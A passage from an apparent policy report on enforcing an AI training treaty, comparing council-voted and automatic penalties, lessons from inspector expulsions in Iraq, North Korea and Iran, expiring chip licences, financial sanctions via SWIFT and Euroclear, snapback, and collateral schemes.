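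Requiring a vote before any penalty reduces this danger, but it also protects states that did break the treaty. In the main example of the previous section, a breach was worth 1.35 to A, compliance 1 and an open race 0.9. Suppose the AI detects 80 per cent of breaches but also accuses a compliant state 20 per cent of the time. The table compares an automatic penalty with two kinds of council. A careful council approves 60 per cent of correct findings and 20 per cent of false ones. A divided council, in which A's allies block most votes, approves 20 per cent of correct and false findings alike.

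| Who decides on the penalty | Chance of punishment if A is guilty | Chance if A is innocent | Penalty must exceed | Penalty must stay below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody (automatic) | 80% | 20% | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Careful council | 48% | 4% | 0.80 | 2.50 |
| Divided council | 16% | 4% | 2.92 | 2.50 |

The lower limit is the smallest penalty that would deter A, and the upper limit is the penalty above which false accusations make the treaty worse than an open race. Only under the careful council is the lower limit below the upper one. An automatic penalty could work only if the AI's rate of accusing compliant states fell below about 18 per cent. The divided council fails because it rarely punishes anyone, and its members would probably be most reluctant to punish a powerful state.

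The parties could instead make only the mildest consequences automatic. If the AI found that A had broken the treaty, B might immediately receive the AI's evidence and the right to inspect the suspected data centre, while freezing A's assets would still require a vote. A would then lose little from a false alarm, and its allies on the council could not delay the warning to B.

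## What is left when a state expels its inspectors

The best evidence about A's training run comes from sensors inside A's data centres, and A can remove them. Its soldiers guard the buildings, its engineers run the networks, and its border officials decide which inspectors may enter. A treaty can forbid A to interfere with the sensors, but the treaty itself places no one in the building who could stop A. Consent-based enforcement is enforcement that works only while the target continues to allow this kind of access or cooperation.

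Removing the cameras gives B ambiguous evidence of cheating. A may be hiding a forbidden run, but it may also suspect the inspectors of spying for B, or want better terms. Suppose B initially sees a 20 per cent chance that A is cheating, and believes A would expel the inspectors 60 per cent of the time if it were cheating and 20 per cent of the time if it were not. After an expulsion, B should raise its estimate to about 43 per cent, which means A is still more likely to be innocent than guilty.

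Arms inspectors have lost access in Iraq, North Korea and Iran, and the same signal meant something different each time.

### Iraq, 1991 to 1998

Iraq accepted inspections because it had lost a war. After a coalition drove its army out of Kuwait in 1991, the UN Security Council required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks nuclear sites around the world, inspected the nuclear programme, and a new body, the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM), inspected the rest.

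The Brazilian diplomat Celso Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, reported for a UN review panel that UNSCOM's inspectors had accounted for 817 of Iraq's 819 imported long-range missiles. They had also supervised or certified the elimination of more than 88,000 chemical munitions. The IAEA had removed the last weapon-usable nuclear material from Iraq by February 1994. But Iraq hid the full extent of its biological weapons programme until 1995, four years after inspections began.

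Iraq then shut the inspectors out in stages. In November 1997, according to UNSCOM's *Chronology of Main Events*, it ordered the commission's American staff to leave. It ended disarmament inspections on 5 August 1998 and routine monitoring on 31 October. Four days later UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, told the Security Council he could no longer offer "any level of assurance" that Iraq was complying, according to the commission's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the activities of the Special Commission* (1999). The United States and Britain prepared to bomb Iraq. According to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group, they called off the attack at the last moment, on 15 November, after Iraq promised full access.

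UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan (1998), in *Letter dated 15 December 1998 from the Secretary-General*, sent the Council two conflicting reports on the month that followed. The IAEA reported that it had received the cooperation it needed, but Butler concluded that Iraq had not cooperated fully. Most monitoring visits had gone ahead, but Iraqi officials had withheld documents, emptied one building before the inspectors arrived, and kept a chemical team out of another because it was a Friday. Annan suggested three options, none of which involved force. The Council could put off its review of Iraq's compliance, give Iraq more time, or hold the review anyway.

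Butler withdrew his staff on 16 December for their safety, and American and British forces attacked the same day. America's most senior general said the government had decided in November to strike at once if Butler's report was negative. But the Institute for Palestine Studies' *Wednesday, December 16, 1998* also cites sources who said the White House told commanders on 13 December, two days before the report, to expect a strike that week.

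UNSCOM never returned. It could no longer check the tags on Iraq's permitted missiles, 249 of which its inspectors had examined that month. Iraq stopped reporting its imports of sensitive goods. UNSCOM's surveillance flights ended, including those by high-altitude U-2 aircraft.

After the inspectors left, intelligence analysts convinced the Clinton administration that Iraq had rebuilt its weapons programmes, as Kenneth Pollack, who served on the National Security Council at the time, recalled in a piece published by Brookings (2016), a Washington think tank. He had argued for an invasion in a 2002 book. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, four months after UNSCOM's successor began work in Iraq. Charles Duelfer, who led the later American search for weapons, found that Iraq had not restarted its nuclear, chemical or biological programmes, the Arms Control Association reported.

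### North Korea, 2002 and 2009

In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze a reactor and a plutonium-extraction plant at Nyongbyon in return for fuel oil and new power reactors. IAEA inspectors stayed at the site to check the freeze. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* describes how the deal broke down. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a uranium enrichment programme. The consortium that supplied the oil suspended deliveries from December, and on 12 December North Korea said it was lifting the freeze because of the lost oil.

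The IAEA's *Implementation of Safeguards in the Democratic People's Republic of Korea* (2002) describes how North Korea dismantled the agency's monitoring in less than two weeks. On 21 December, North Korean staff cut most of the seals at the reactor. The next day they cut the seals on a pond that held more than 8,000 spent fuel rods, from which the country could extract plutonium. By 24 December they had disabled the cameras at the extraction plant, and on 27 December the government told the inspectors to leave. The inspectors took home the broken seals and the tapes from all 15 cameras. According to the IAEA, the North Koreans had covered the cameras and turned them to the wall. The inspectors still had a record of the site up to that point, but they could not add to it.

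The expulsion was urgent because North Korea could extract plutonium from its fuel rods. Joe Biden, then a senator, told the Los Angeles Times (2002) that the country could build four or five additional weapons within months of starting to do so. The diplomatic response was slower. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003, the IAEA's board referred the case to the Security Council in February, and in April the Council expressed "concern". North Korea carried out its first nuclear test on 9 October 2006, three years and nine months after it ordered the inspectors out, and the Council imposed sanctions five days later.

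The inspectors came back in July 2007, after North Korea agreed in talks with five other countries to shut down its plants at Nyongbyon. They confirmed the shutdown and fitted new seals. In September 2008 North Korea asked them to take the seals off the plutonium plant, and in April 2009 it ended all cooperation. This time the inspectors removed their own equipment before they left.

Other countries owned the oil that North Korea relied on, so it could not prevent them from cutting off the supply, which they did. But the cutoff also gave North Korea a reason, or at least an excuse, to remove the seals and cameras inside the country. An enforcer that penalizes A from outside should expect to lose the ability to monitor A's data centres in the same way.

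### Iran since 2022

In June 2022, Iran took down 27 cameras installed under the 2015 nuclear deal, after the IAEA's board criticised it for failing to explain traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared enrichment plants, but they could no longer track how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, the country was making.

The next break in inspections began with attacks by other states. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its inspection agreement, and Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites the next day. The United States struck three of them on 22 June. Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026), a Persian text of a later IAEA report, states that the agency stopped its inspections when the attacks began and withdrew its staff at the end of June for their safety. Iran's president did not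 sign the law suspending cooperation until 2 July.

On 12 June, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. The IAEA was due to visit it the next day, but the bombing prevented the visit. According to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), the agency still didn't know the plant's exact location in November 2026.

Iran and the IAEA agreed on new inspection procedures in Cairo in September 2025, and IMNA's *IAEA Confirms Resumption of Nuclear Inspections in Iran* reported that inspectors had returned to sites the attacks had not damaged. UN sanctions returned later that month, and Iran declared the Cairo deal over on 20 November, the day the IAEA's board asked for regular reports on Iran's uranium. American and Israeli strikes began another war on 28 February 2026, and the fighting again halted inspections in Iran.

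By mid-November 2026, inspectors had regained access only to Iran's Bushehr power station. Arab News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reported that the IAEA's board had referred Iran to the Security Council in September. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reported that on 15 November an Iranian deputy foreign minister ruled out access to the bombed sites until Iran's conditions were met and the war was over for good.

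The IAEA therefore cannot account for 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for up to ten nuclear weapons if Iran enriched it further. Inspectors have lost what they call "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken record of where the material is, kept through seals, cameras and measurements (Al-Monitor, 2026). After a long gap, the old record is a poor guide to where the material is now. The gap doesn't prove that Iran has diverted any of it.

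### How long the world had to respond

| Country | How access ended | Time to an attack | Time to a nuclear test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq | Iraq halted all inspections on 31 October 1998; UNSCOM finally withdrew on 16 December | 46 days after the halt, and the same day as the final withdrawal | No test; programme not restarted by 2003 |
| North Korea | The government told the inspectors to leave on 27 December 2002 | No attack | Three years and nine months |
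| Iran | Inspections stopped when Israel attacked on 13 June 2025; Iran suspended cooperation on 2 July | The attack came first | No test reported by mid-November 2026 |

North Korea expelled its inspectors outright, but in Iraq and Iran the inspectors left because of an attack or the prospect of one, and the government then refused to readmit them. A treaty that treated any interruption of monitoring as a breach would have penalized Iran for being bombed. A better rule would find a breach only if the state still refused to readmit inspectors after a fixed period. The enforcer could then act without first proving that the state was training a forbidden model. But the parties would still have to agree on what a state owes them while another state is attacking it.

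National governments decided whether to use force in every case. President Clinton ordered the 1998 strikes, with British support, while the Security Council still had Annan's letter before it. Israel's government chose to attack Iran, and the American government joined. The inspection agencies had no say, although their findings affected the timing. If the American general's account is right, Washington had decided a month earlier that Butler's report would trigger the strikes.

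A deadline for AI would have to be far shorter than the three years and nine months North Korea took, since North Korea had to extract plutonium and build a device. In Gan's model of a paused AI race, the response window is at most a year. A state could also prepare its code and data before expelling its inspectors.

### Which levers survive

The enforcer's levers fall into three groups according to what A can do to them:

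- **Levers that need continued access.** These include cameras, seals, inspectors and any network link that carries an order to switch off A's chips. A can end them by cutting a cable or closing a gate.
- **Levers held outside A's territory.** Money in foreign banks, spare parts and deliveries of new chips belong here. A can't reach them, but it can prepare for their loss by building stockpiles or finding other suppliers.
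- **Levers that lapse unless renewed.** The main example is an operating licence, a signed, expiring permission without which a chip will not run. If A blocks the enforcer's messages, it also blocks the renewal.

A state can block an order to switch off a chip by isolating the chip. If the chip needs a licence that expires, isolation prevents renewal, and the chip shuts down when the licence runs out. Inspectors in Iraq, North Korea and Iran had no comparable mechanism, and a camera's loss of contact with the IAEA in Vienna did not affect the reactor it was monitoring.

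Outside pressure can continue for years after inspectors leave, as the sanctions on Iraq did. Duelfer told a congressional committee that the sanctions had limited Iraq's ability to make banned weapons and changed Saddam Hussein's behaviour, because ending the sanctions was his main aim. Duelfer also thought they could not have lasted indefinitely. Their effect is hard to separate from that of the threat of attack, or of the inspections, which had destroyed most of the weapons before 1998.

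When the parties calculate whether a penalty is large enough, they should count only the parts A cannot disable first. In the main example, the expected penalty must exceed 0.35. Suppose the enforcer could impose a loss of 0.8 with certainty, 0.5 by shutting down chips over a network and 0.3 by freezing money abroad. If A cuts the network before it starts the run, it loses only 0.3, which is too little to deter the breach.

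### If A cuts the links and locks the doors

Suppose A does this with the 100,000 declared chips from the earlier example, which it needs for a run of 70 million chip-hours. Assume that 6 per cent of the chips fail each year, that A has no spares, and that every licence lasts seven days and was renewed just before A acted.

| Lever | After a day | After a month | After a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and remote off-switches | No longer work | No longer work | No longer work, and old records are a poor guide |
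| Money held abroad | Frozen, if the banks act at once | A struggles to pay for imports | Weaker if A has found other ways to pay |
| Spare parts and new chips | Almost no effect | A has lost about 500 chips | A has lost about 6,000 chips and received no newer ones |
| Seven-day licences | All chips still run | All chips have stopped, unless A has defeated the lock | Depends on whether A can alter or replace the chips |

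Withholding spare parts would barely slow this run, which would take A's chips about 29 days. Losing 500 chips would delay it by only a few hours. An embargo could still matter if A wanted to train a larger model the following year.

The licences work well only if they are short. In seven days, A's chips can do 16.8 million chip-hours, about a quarter of what the run needs. If the licences lasted 30 days, A could cut the links just after renewal and get 72 million chip-hours, enough to finish. Even the seven-day licence fails if A has secretly completed 80 per cent of the work beforehand, so the enforcer still needs good monitoring before the break.

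Short licences can hurt A even when it is innocent. If a damaged cable cut off its data centres for eight days, every chip there would stop, including those that hospitals rely on. B might even cut the cable deliberately. A would probably ask for a longer licence or an emergency supply of renewals, and either would let it run its chips for longer during a real breach.

After a year, the table's entries become much less certain. A's engineers could have tried to remove the lock with no inspector there to notice. Returning inspectors could count the chips, but they might not be able to tell what the chips had computed. A trained model is much easier to hide than a reactor, since A can copy it onto storage drives and move it elsewhere.

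### What force achieved

Levers still matter after an expulsion, even though B can bomb A's data centres, because the threat of force may not restore full or lasting access. In Iraq, the threat helped inspectors return on 17 November 1998, three days after Iraq backed down to avoid an attack. But the access lasted only a month, and Iraq still withheld much of what UNSCOM wanted.

The bombing itself achieved less. American and British forces hit about 100 Iraqi weapons-production facilities in four days, according to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *December 16, 1998*. The CIA recounts that Iraq kept UNSCOM out afterwards, and that the Security Council argued for a year before voting for a replacement. Soon after the bombing, the Acronym Institute worried that the attack's main effect might be to weaken the UN's ability to contain Iraq. The 2003 invasion did settle what weapons Iraq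 had, but it meant fighting a war to remove stockpiles that did not exist.

Nobody attacked North Korea's nuclear sites before it tested a weapon, but bombing them might not have prevented the test, because North Korea already had the fuel rods.

In Iran, force did more physical damage. The IAEA's director-general, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in October 2026 that his agency had seen no attempt to repair or rebuild the damaged facilities since June 2025. But ThePrint reported in February 2026 that the IAEA and Western governments believed most of Iran's most dangerous stock, its uranium enriched to 60 per cent, had survived. The attacks set back Iran's ability to enrich more uranium, but nobody outside Iran can now verify where the existing stock is.

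Bombing A's data centres would probably have a similar result. It could stop a run in progress, but copies of a finished model might survive elsewhere. It would also make A less willing to let inspectors return. The Iranian deputy minister who refused access in November said the IAEA's request was probably meant to assess how well American weapons had worked. Whatever the agency's motives, an inspector's account of what survived at a bombed site would help an attacker choose the next targets.

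## Automatic financial sanctions

A freeze on A's money abroad would stay in force even if A expelled inspectors. Governments already use such freezes against large states and have tried to make some penalties take effect without a new decision each time.

### How money crosses a border

Suppose a company in A owes a foreign supplier $10 million for cooling equipment for the secret data centre. The company's bank has no account at the supplier's bank, but it has a dollar account at a correspondent bank in New York. Correspondents act as agents for banks in other countries. Their services include wire transfers, deposits and paperwork, according to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago.

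A's bank sends the correspondent an instruction to pay, usually over SWIFT, a cooperative run by banks near Brussels that carries messages but holds no money. The correspondent deducts $10 million from the account of A's bank and sends the payment through a clearing system, which settles what banks owe one another. The supplier's bank then credits the supplier.

Sanctions can also freeze A's foreign savings. If A's central bank owns foreign bonds, its ownership is an entry in the books of a custodian such as Euroclear, a Belgian company that holds securities for banks and governments. Euroclear collects the interest and repayments and passes them on. If it freezes A's account, A still owns the bonds but can't sell them or spend those payments.

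Governments can aim sanctions at assets, custody services or access to the payment system (Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada, 2023, *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*).

| Step | Who runs it in this example | How to stop it | What A loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | SWIFT, in Belgium | Disconnect A's banks | The standard way to instruct foreign banks |
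| Correspondent account | A New York bank | Freeze or close the account | The balance, and dollar payments through that bank |
| Clearing | A dollar clearing system in New York | Bar payments that involve A | Most payments in dollars |
| Custody | Euroclear, in Belgium | Refuse to transfer securities or pay out cash | The use of its savings |

If A's banks are disconnected from SWIFT, they keep their balances and can still send payment instructions by slower means. Freezing the central bank's bonds blocks its access to those savings but lets ordinary trade continue.

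### Watching payments and cutting them off

These institutions became chokepoints for commercial reasons. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) describes how SWIFT grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to some 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016. Each bank that joined made the network more useful to the others and harder to leave. States with authority over such a hub can then use it to coerce others, which Farrell and Newman call weaponised interdependence.

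Farrell and Newman describe two ways a state can use a hub. It can read the information that passes through (the "panopticon effect"), and it can deny others the use of the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). In 1992, SWIFT refused to give its records to an international anti-money-laundering body. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury subpoenaed them and used them to trace terrorist financing. SWIFT kept a copy of its records in Virginia, which made the subpoena especially hard to refuse.

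A state needs legal or physical control of the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that control. The United States has both for finance, provided its European allies agree. Farrell and Newman argue that, on the internet, the United States could obtain data from American companies but had no comparable legal means to make them cut off other countries.

States could likewise grant the power to read payment data separately from the power to cut off banks. An AI that could only read the data might notice the payment for A's cooling equipment and add it to the evidence from power meters. Cutting off A's banks would lead them to move their business to channels the AI can't read, so an AI with both powers would do better to finish collecting evidence first.

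### Iran's two disconnections

Nineteen Iranian banks and 25 other Iranian institutions used SWIFT in 2010. In January 2012 an American campaign group pressed SWIFT to expel them, and in February a US Senate committee backed a measure that would have allowed sanctions on SWIFT. In March the EU banned messaging services for the targeted Iranian banks, and SWIFT disconnected them, including Iran's central bank.

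Iran's crude oil exports roughly halved between 2011 and 2013, and its economy shrank in 2012. But the EU stopped buying Iranian oil in the same period, and the United States threatened foreign banks that handled payments for it. The losses reflect the combined effect of these measures, so nobody can say with confidence how much cutting Iranian banks off from SWIFT contributed.

Iran did change its policy. Its foreign minister told an interviewer in July 2015 that the nuclear deal would be "made or broken" by whether Washington lifted its sanctions. The deal ended the SWIFT measures. In return, Iran would give up two thirds of its centrifuges and 98 per cent of its enriched uranium, according to the American account in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

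The second disconnection had no such result. The United States left the deal in 2018 and threatened SWIFT with sanctions. SWIFT dropped key Iranian banks again, although the EU opposed the move and international inspectors still reported that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran began to exceed those limits in 2019. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that France later told the Council this was Iran's choice, while China's delegate said American pressure had left Iran no alternative.

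Whichever is right, Iran had little financial reason to comply once compliance no longer protected its banks. An enforcer would have to lift penalties as reliably as it imposed them.

### Russia's frozen reserves

In February 2022, within days of Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Western governments froze nearly half of the Russian central bank's reserves. Banker.bg's *Euroclear облекчи правилата за притежателите на замразени руски ценни книжа* (2026) puts the total at about €300 billion, while Topky.sk's *Moskva priznáva obrovské odškodné* puts it at about €260 billion. The higher figure may be a dollar amount mislabeled as euros, since €260 billion was worth roughly $300 billion.

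Most of the money is at Euroclear, which reported €204 billion in frozen Russian assets at the end of September 2026. Kommersant's *Euroclear в 2026 году получил доход €3,6 млрд от замороженных активов России* (2026) puts Euroclear's balance sheet at €244 billion, so the frozen assets make up more than four fifths of it. Kyiv Independent's *Russia's legal siege over assets continues* (2026) treats the €204 billion as Russian state property, but Banker.bg reports that private investors owned about €13 billion of a slightly smaller total in March.

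The EU has frozen this money without confiscating it, so Russia keeps its legal claim. Euroclear invests the cash that builds up, and earned €3.6 billion from it in the first nine months of 2026. Euroclear passes most of the interest to the EU to support Ukraine, and these payments have reached €8 billion since July 2024. Senior EU officials told the Kyiv Independent that using the assets themselves would be at the bottom of their list of options.

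The freeze caused an immediate shock. Russia's central bank more than doubled its main interest rate, to 20 per cent, and the government restricted transfers abroad. But Russia kept earning money from oil and gas. According to official figures, its economy shrank by only 1 or 2 per cent in 2022 and grew by about 4 per cent in 2023. The freeze didn't stop the invasion, and in October 2026 Ukrainian politicians were still asking for the frozen money to pay for Ukraine's defence.

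The frozen sum equaled about a sixth of Russia's prewar annual output. A government that expected a secret training run to bring it lasting dominance might accept a loss of that size. It would also be better prepared than Russia, which was surprised by the 2022 freeze. Russia had cut its dollar holdings after earlier sanctions, but it had put part of the money into euros, much of it held in Belgium. If a treaty announced the penalty in advance, A would know which assets to bring home before it started the run.

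### How snapback turned the veto around

The Security Council can normally impose sanctions only if nine of its fifteen members vote for them and none of the five permanent members vetoes them. Resolution 2231, which endorsed the 2015 deal with Iran, got around the veto by having the Council vote on whether to keep the old sanctions lifted. Its "snapback" clause has three steps:

1. A state that belongs to the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
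2. If no member puts forward a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president must do so.
3. If the Council has not adopted such a resolution within 30 days of the notification, six earlier sanctions resolutions apply again at midnight Greenwich Mean Time.

Any permanent member could restore the sanctions by vetoing the resolution to keep them lifted, and members opposed to sanctions could not veto their return. The drafters also let the state that complained stop the process by reporting that Iran had resolved the issue, and they protected lawful contracts from retroactive sanctions.

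Britain, France and Germany started the process on 28 August 2025, according to The Algemeiner's *UN Security Council Decides Not to Lift Iran Sanctions* (2025). They had little time left because the clause was due to expire on 18 October. On 19 September, four members voted for a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted, nine voted against and two abstained. The draft was five votes short of passing, so it failed without a veto. A week later the Council rejected, by the same numbers, a Russian and Chinese proposal to extend the deal's terms for six months.

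The sanctions returned on 27 September, but Russia and China deny it. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2025) quotes Russia's representative as saying, "There has been no snapback and there will be no snapback." Russia argues that the three European states had lost the right to complain by breaking the deal themselves. Britain's representative answered that the clause requires only a notification from a participant.

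A similar dispute had already blocked the clause once. The United States tried to trigger it in August 2020, two years after leaving the deal, but thirteen Council members objected that the country was no longer a participant, and the Council took no action.

Russia and China have since obstructed the institutions that would supervise the sanctions. The Council's Iran committee has no chair and can't work, and in April 2026 the two governments rejected eight candidates for its panel of experts. In September they vetoed an American draft, supported by eleven members, to extend the panel's mandate for a year, according to The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring* (2026). Britain maintains that the sanctions still bind every UN member, but China's government holds that they no longer forbid Chinese banks from handling Iranian payments.

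Snapback therefore made the legal duty to impose sanctions automatic, but governments still had to carry it out. It did not produce the concessions the Europeans wanted, since Iran ended its new arrangement with inspectors two months later.

Thirty days would also be too slow for an AI treaty. A's secret run takes about 29 days, so A could finish the day before the sanctions applied, even if B complained on the first day.

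### How the EU avoided fining its own members

The EU's deficit rules were less automatic, and governments did not fine a country for the size of its deficit in either of the best-known tests. Members are supposed to keep their annual budget deficits below 3 per cent of national output, and euro countries that persistently exceed the limit can be fined. In November 2003, when France and Germany were over the limit, the European Commission, the EU's executive, asked finance ministers to move both countries a step closer to penalties. Too few agreed, and the ministers suspended the procedure. The EU's highest court annulled the suspension in 2004, but it could not make ministers vote for the next step.

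A 2011 reform reversed the voting rule, much as snapback had to do for Iran. A fine proposed by the Commission now takes effect unless a large majority of governments rejects it within a short deadline. In 2016 ministers found that Spain and Portugal had not done enough to reduce their deficits, which exposed each to a fine of up to 0.2 per cent of its output. The Commission proposed a fine of zero, citing the countries' economic difficulties and reforms, and the governments accepted.

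The reform had made it hard for governments to block a fine, but the Commission still had to propose one. If the treaty fixed the amount beforehand, an AI's finding could trigger the fine without a proposal, but the Commission could then no longer consider the circumstances. That may be tolerable for a clear breach, such as an oversized training run, but less so for a disputed power meter reading.

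The EU has also changed the default for Russia's frozen reserves. It used to renew the freeze every six months, and a single member's refusal could have released the money. Since December 2025 the freeze has been indefinite, so ending it would require a new decision.

### What an AI would need to freeze A's money

The enforcer would need legal authority wherever the money is. European law binds SWIFT and Euroclear, and American law binds the New York banks. Belgium or the EU, for example, would have to pass a law requiring Euroclear to freeze A's assets when it receives a finding signed digitally by the enforcer. Some assets fall under more than one government. Banker.bg reports that Euroclear had required American permission to release certain dollar payments, and dropped the requirement in some cases only after consulting the authorities.

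The law would also have to protect the company from the state it penalizes. Sanctions on Russia and Russian countermeasures directly cost Euroclear €233 million in the first nine months of 2026, including €162 million set aside for claims in Russian courts. In May a Moscow court ordered it to pay Russia's central bank the equivalent of about €200 billion. Euroclear is contesting the claim. A European law can't stop a Russian court from seizing assets that Euroclear or its clients hold in Russia.

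To act without human help, the AI would then need write access, meaning the ability to change the institution's records. At SWIFT it would have to add A's banks to a list of blocked users, and at Euroclear, mark A's accounts as frozen. Without write access, it could only send the institution's employees an order, which their government could tell them to ignore.

Broad write access to a payment hub is dangerous because an intruder who gained it could stop any country's payments, including those for food and medicine. The software should therefore let the AI freeze only named accounts of treaty members, up to an agreed amount, and give it no way to transfer money. A freeze could expire after 14 days unless a council confirmed it. Most of the effects of a wrongful freeze could then be undone, though a bank that missed its payments during it might already have failed.

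Even with these powers, the AI would depend on its host. Engineers at SWIFT or Euroclear could cancel its credentials, and the host's legislature could repeal the law. Enforcement through a bank in Belgium needs the continuing consent of Belgium and the EU, though not of A.

### Why the host is hard to punish

A state can order the institutions on its territory to ignore a penalty against it. If the enforcer told New York banks to stop clearing payments for the American government, that government could make it illegal for them to comply. The United States also has much less to freeze abroad than China, whose central bank holds more than $3 trillion in foreign reserves. The United States needs few reserves because it borrows and pays in its own currency.

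Suppose that a freeze is a penalty of 0.5 for either bloc on the scale used earlier, and that the expected penalty must exceed 0.35 to deter a breach. If the enforcer can impose the freeze on A with a probability of 0.8, the expected penalty is 0.4, which is enough. If B hosts the hubs and can block the order most of the time, the probability against B might be 0.2, which makes the expected penalty only 0.1. The treaty would then deter A but not B, so A would have good reason not to sign it unless B deposited money in advance somewhere outside B's control.

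The country where a hub is based doesn't always have the most power over it. SWIFT is based in Belgium, and Farrell and Newman thought the United States would have had difficulty using it against united European opposition. Yet SWIFT gave in to American threats in 2018 despite the EU's objections. If Europe tried to disconnect American banks, Washington could threaten SWIFT's member banks with the loss of their dollar business.

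### Ways around the chokepoints

A state that fears a freeze can use other payment systems or hold assets that no foreign custodian controls. European governments tried the first approach after 2018 by setting up a company called INSTEX to help trade with Iran avoid American sanctions. It completed only one transaction before they closed it in 2023.

China has done much better with its Cross-Border Interbank Payment System (CIPS), which clears payments in yuan. It opened in October 2015, and by mid-2025 it had 1,683 participants and could reach institutions in more than 180 countries (Shanghai Stock Exchange, 2025). In 2025 it handled 180.2 trillion yuan ($26.4 trillion), up 3 per cent from 2024 (China Daily, 2026). New York's largest private dollar clearing system processes about that much in three weeks. The yuan is still used much less than the dollar worldwide (FXC Intelligence, 2026).

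The comparison understates what CIPS could do for a sanctioned state. A would need only a few countries willing to sell it chips, fuel and food for yuan, so CIPS wouldn't have to replace the dollar everywhere. The greater obstacle is that many banks in CIPS also do business in dollars, which the United States can threaten to cut off if they deal with A. CIPS has also relied on SWIFT for many of its messages, though it has its own channel.

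Gold is harder to freeze if A keeps it at home. The World Gold Council estimates that central banks bought more than 1,000 tonnes a year from 2022 to 2024, about twice their earlier average. Russia had roughly a fifth of its reserves in gold before the invasion, and Western governments could not seize it. But gold is awkward to spend, because A must find a buyer and receive the payment through some bank.

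Banks could bypass correspondents altogether by using digital currencies issued by central banks, which they can exchange directly on a platform called mBridge. By the end of 2025, mBridge had handled almost 500 billion yuan in total, more than 95 per cent of it in China's digital yuan, according to China Daily. That total is less than 0.3 per cent of what CIPS handled in 2025 alone. Xinhua's *26 financial institutions sign on as direct participants with e-CNY Center International* (2026) reports that another 26 institutions, including the Chinese arm of the British bank Standard Chartered, joined China's own cross-border service for the digital yuan in June 2026.

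The alternatives that work best all run through China, so a state that leaves the dollar for the yuan comes to depend on China instead. If A's bloc included China, the bloc would control its own means of avoiding sanctions. An enforcer with access only to SWIFT, Euroclear and the New York banks would lose some of its power over A as the Chinese systems grew. To prevent this, the enforcer would also need write access to CIPS and the digital yuan, which only the Chinese government could grant.

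## Hostages, collateral and escrow

The enforcer could hold something that A deposited when it signed the treaty, rather than search for A's money after a breach. Collateral is something of value that a state would lose if it broke its promise, and escrow is the deposit of collateral with a custodian who releases it on stated conditions. The frozen Russian reserves are not collateral in this sense, because Russia never pledged them as security for a promise.

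Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, argued that enemies who don't trust each other and have no court to turn to might learn from ancient despots and criminals, who exchanged hostages. He noted that textbooks list a "right" to be sued among a company's legal privileges. Few people would lend to a company that was immune from lawsuits, so this liability allows it to borrow. A great power has this kind of immunity and gives up some of it when it hands over a hostage.

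Schelling also saw that the holder can't be sure what a hostage is worth to the giver. A king who sends his daughter to his enemy's court may be unable to prove that he doesn't dislike her. Schelling imagined sending every American five-year-old to kindergarten in Russia. He thought this would rule out an American nuclear attack but wasn't certain the Russians would believe that.

### Why the holder should not want the hostage

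The economist Oliver Williamson applied the idea to companies. His *Credible Commitments* (1983) contrasts threats, which rivals use against each other, with commitments that support cooperation. His book *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985) models a supplier that must invest before it knows whether its customer will take delivery.

Suppose the supplier spends 10 on equipment with no other use, and will spend 20 more to make the goods if the buyer still wants them. The goods are equally likely to turn out to be worth any amount from 0 to 100 to the buyer. If the buyer pays only on delivery, the supplier must charge about 35.5 to break even. The buyer then cancels whenever the goods are worth less than 35.5, although making them would cost only 20. If the buyer instead posts a deposit of 10, which the supplier keeps after a cancellation, the supplier breaks even at a price of 30,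 and the buyer takes the goods whenever they are worth more than 20.

In this model, the best deposit is worth as much to the supplier as to the buyer. If the buyer posts something it values at 10 but the supplier can't use, the supplier has to charge about 33, and the buyer does worse than with no deposit. But a valuable deposit also gives the supplier a reason to bring about a cancellation, such as by withholding information the buyer needs. Williamson thought that a hostage needed only to prove the giver's reliability should be worthless to the holder, and gave the example of a king who loves two daughters equally and should send the ugly one.

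A treaty on AI is closer to the king's situation. No payment would compensate B for losing the race, so the collateral is mainly meant to prevent a breach. In the main example of the earlier sections, compliance is worth 1 to each bloc and an open race from level positions is worth 0.9. If B falsely accuses A, keeps A's collateral and returns to racing, it gives up only 0.1, so it is tempted to do this once the collateral is worth more than 0.1 to it. But A must stand to lose more than 0.35 to be deterred, even if the enforcer never misses a breach. The collateral must therefore be worth less than about 29 per cent as much to B as to A. If the enforcer catches only half of all breaches, A has to stake 0.7 and the limit falls to 14 per cent.

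Exchanging hostages doesn't deter a breach if each side can use what it holds. Suppose A and B each deposit $500 billion with the other. If either breaches the treaty, each keeps the other's money, and neither has lost anything.

### What happened to medieval hostages

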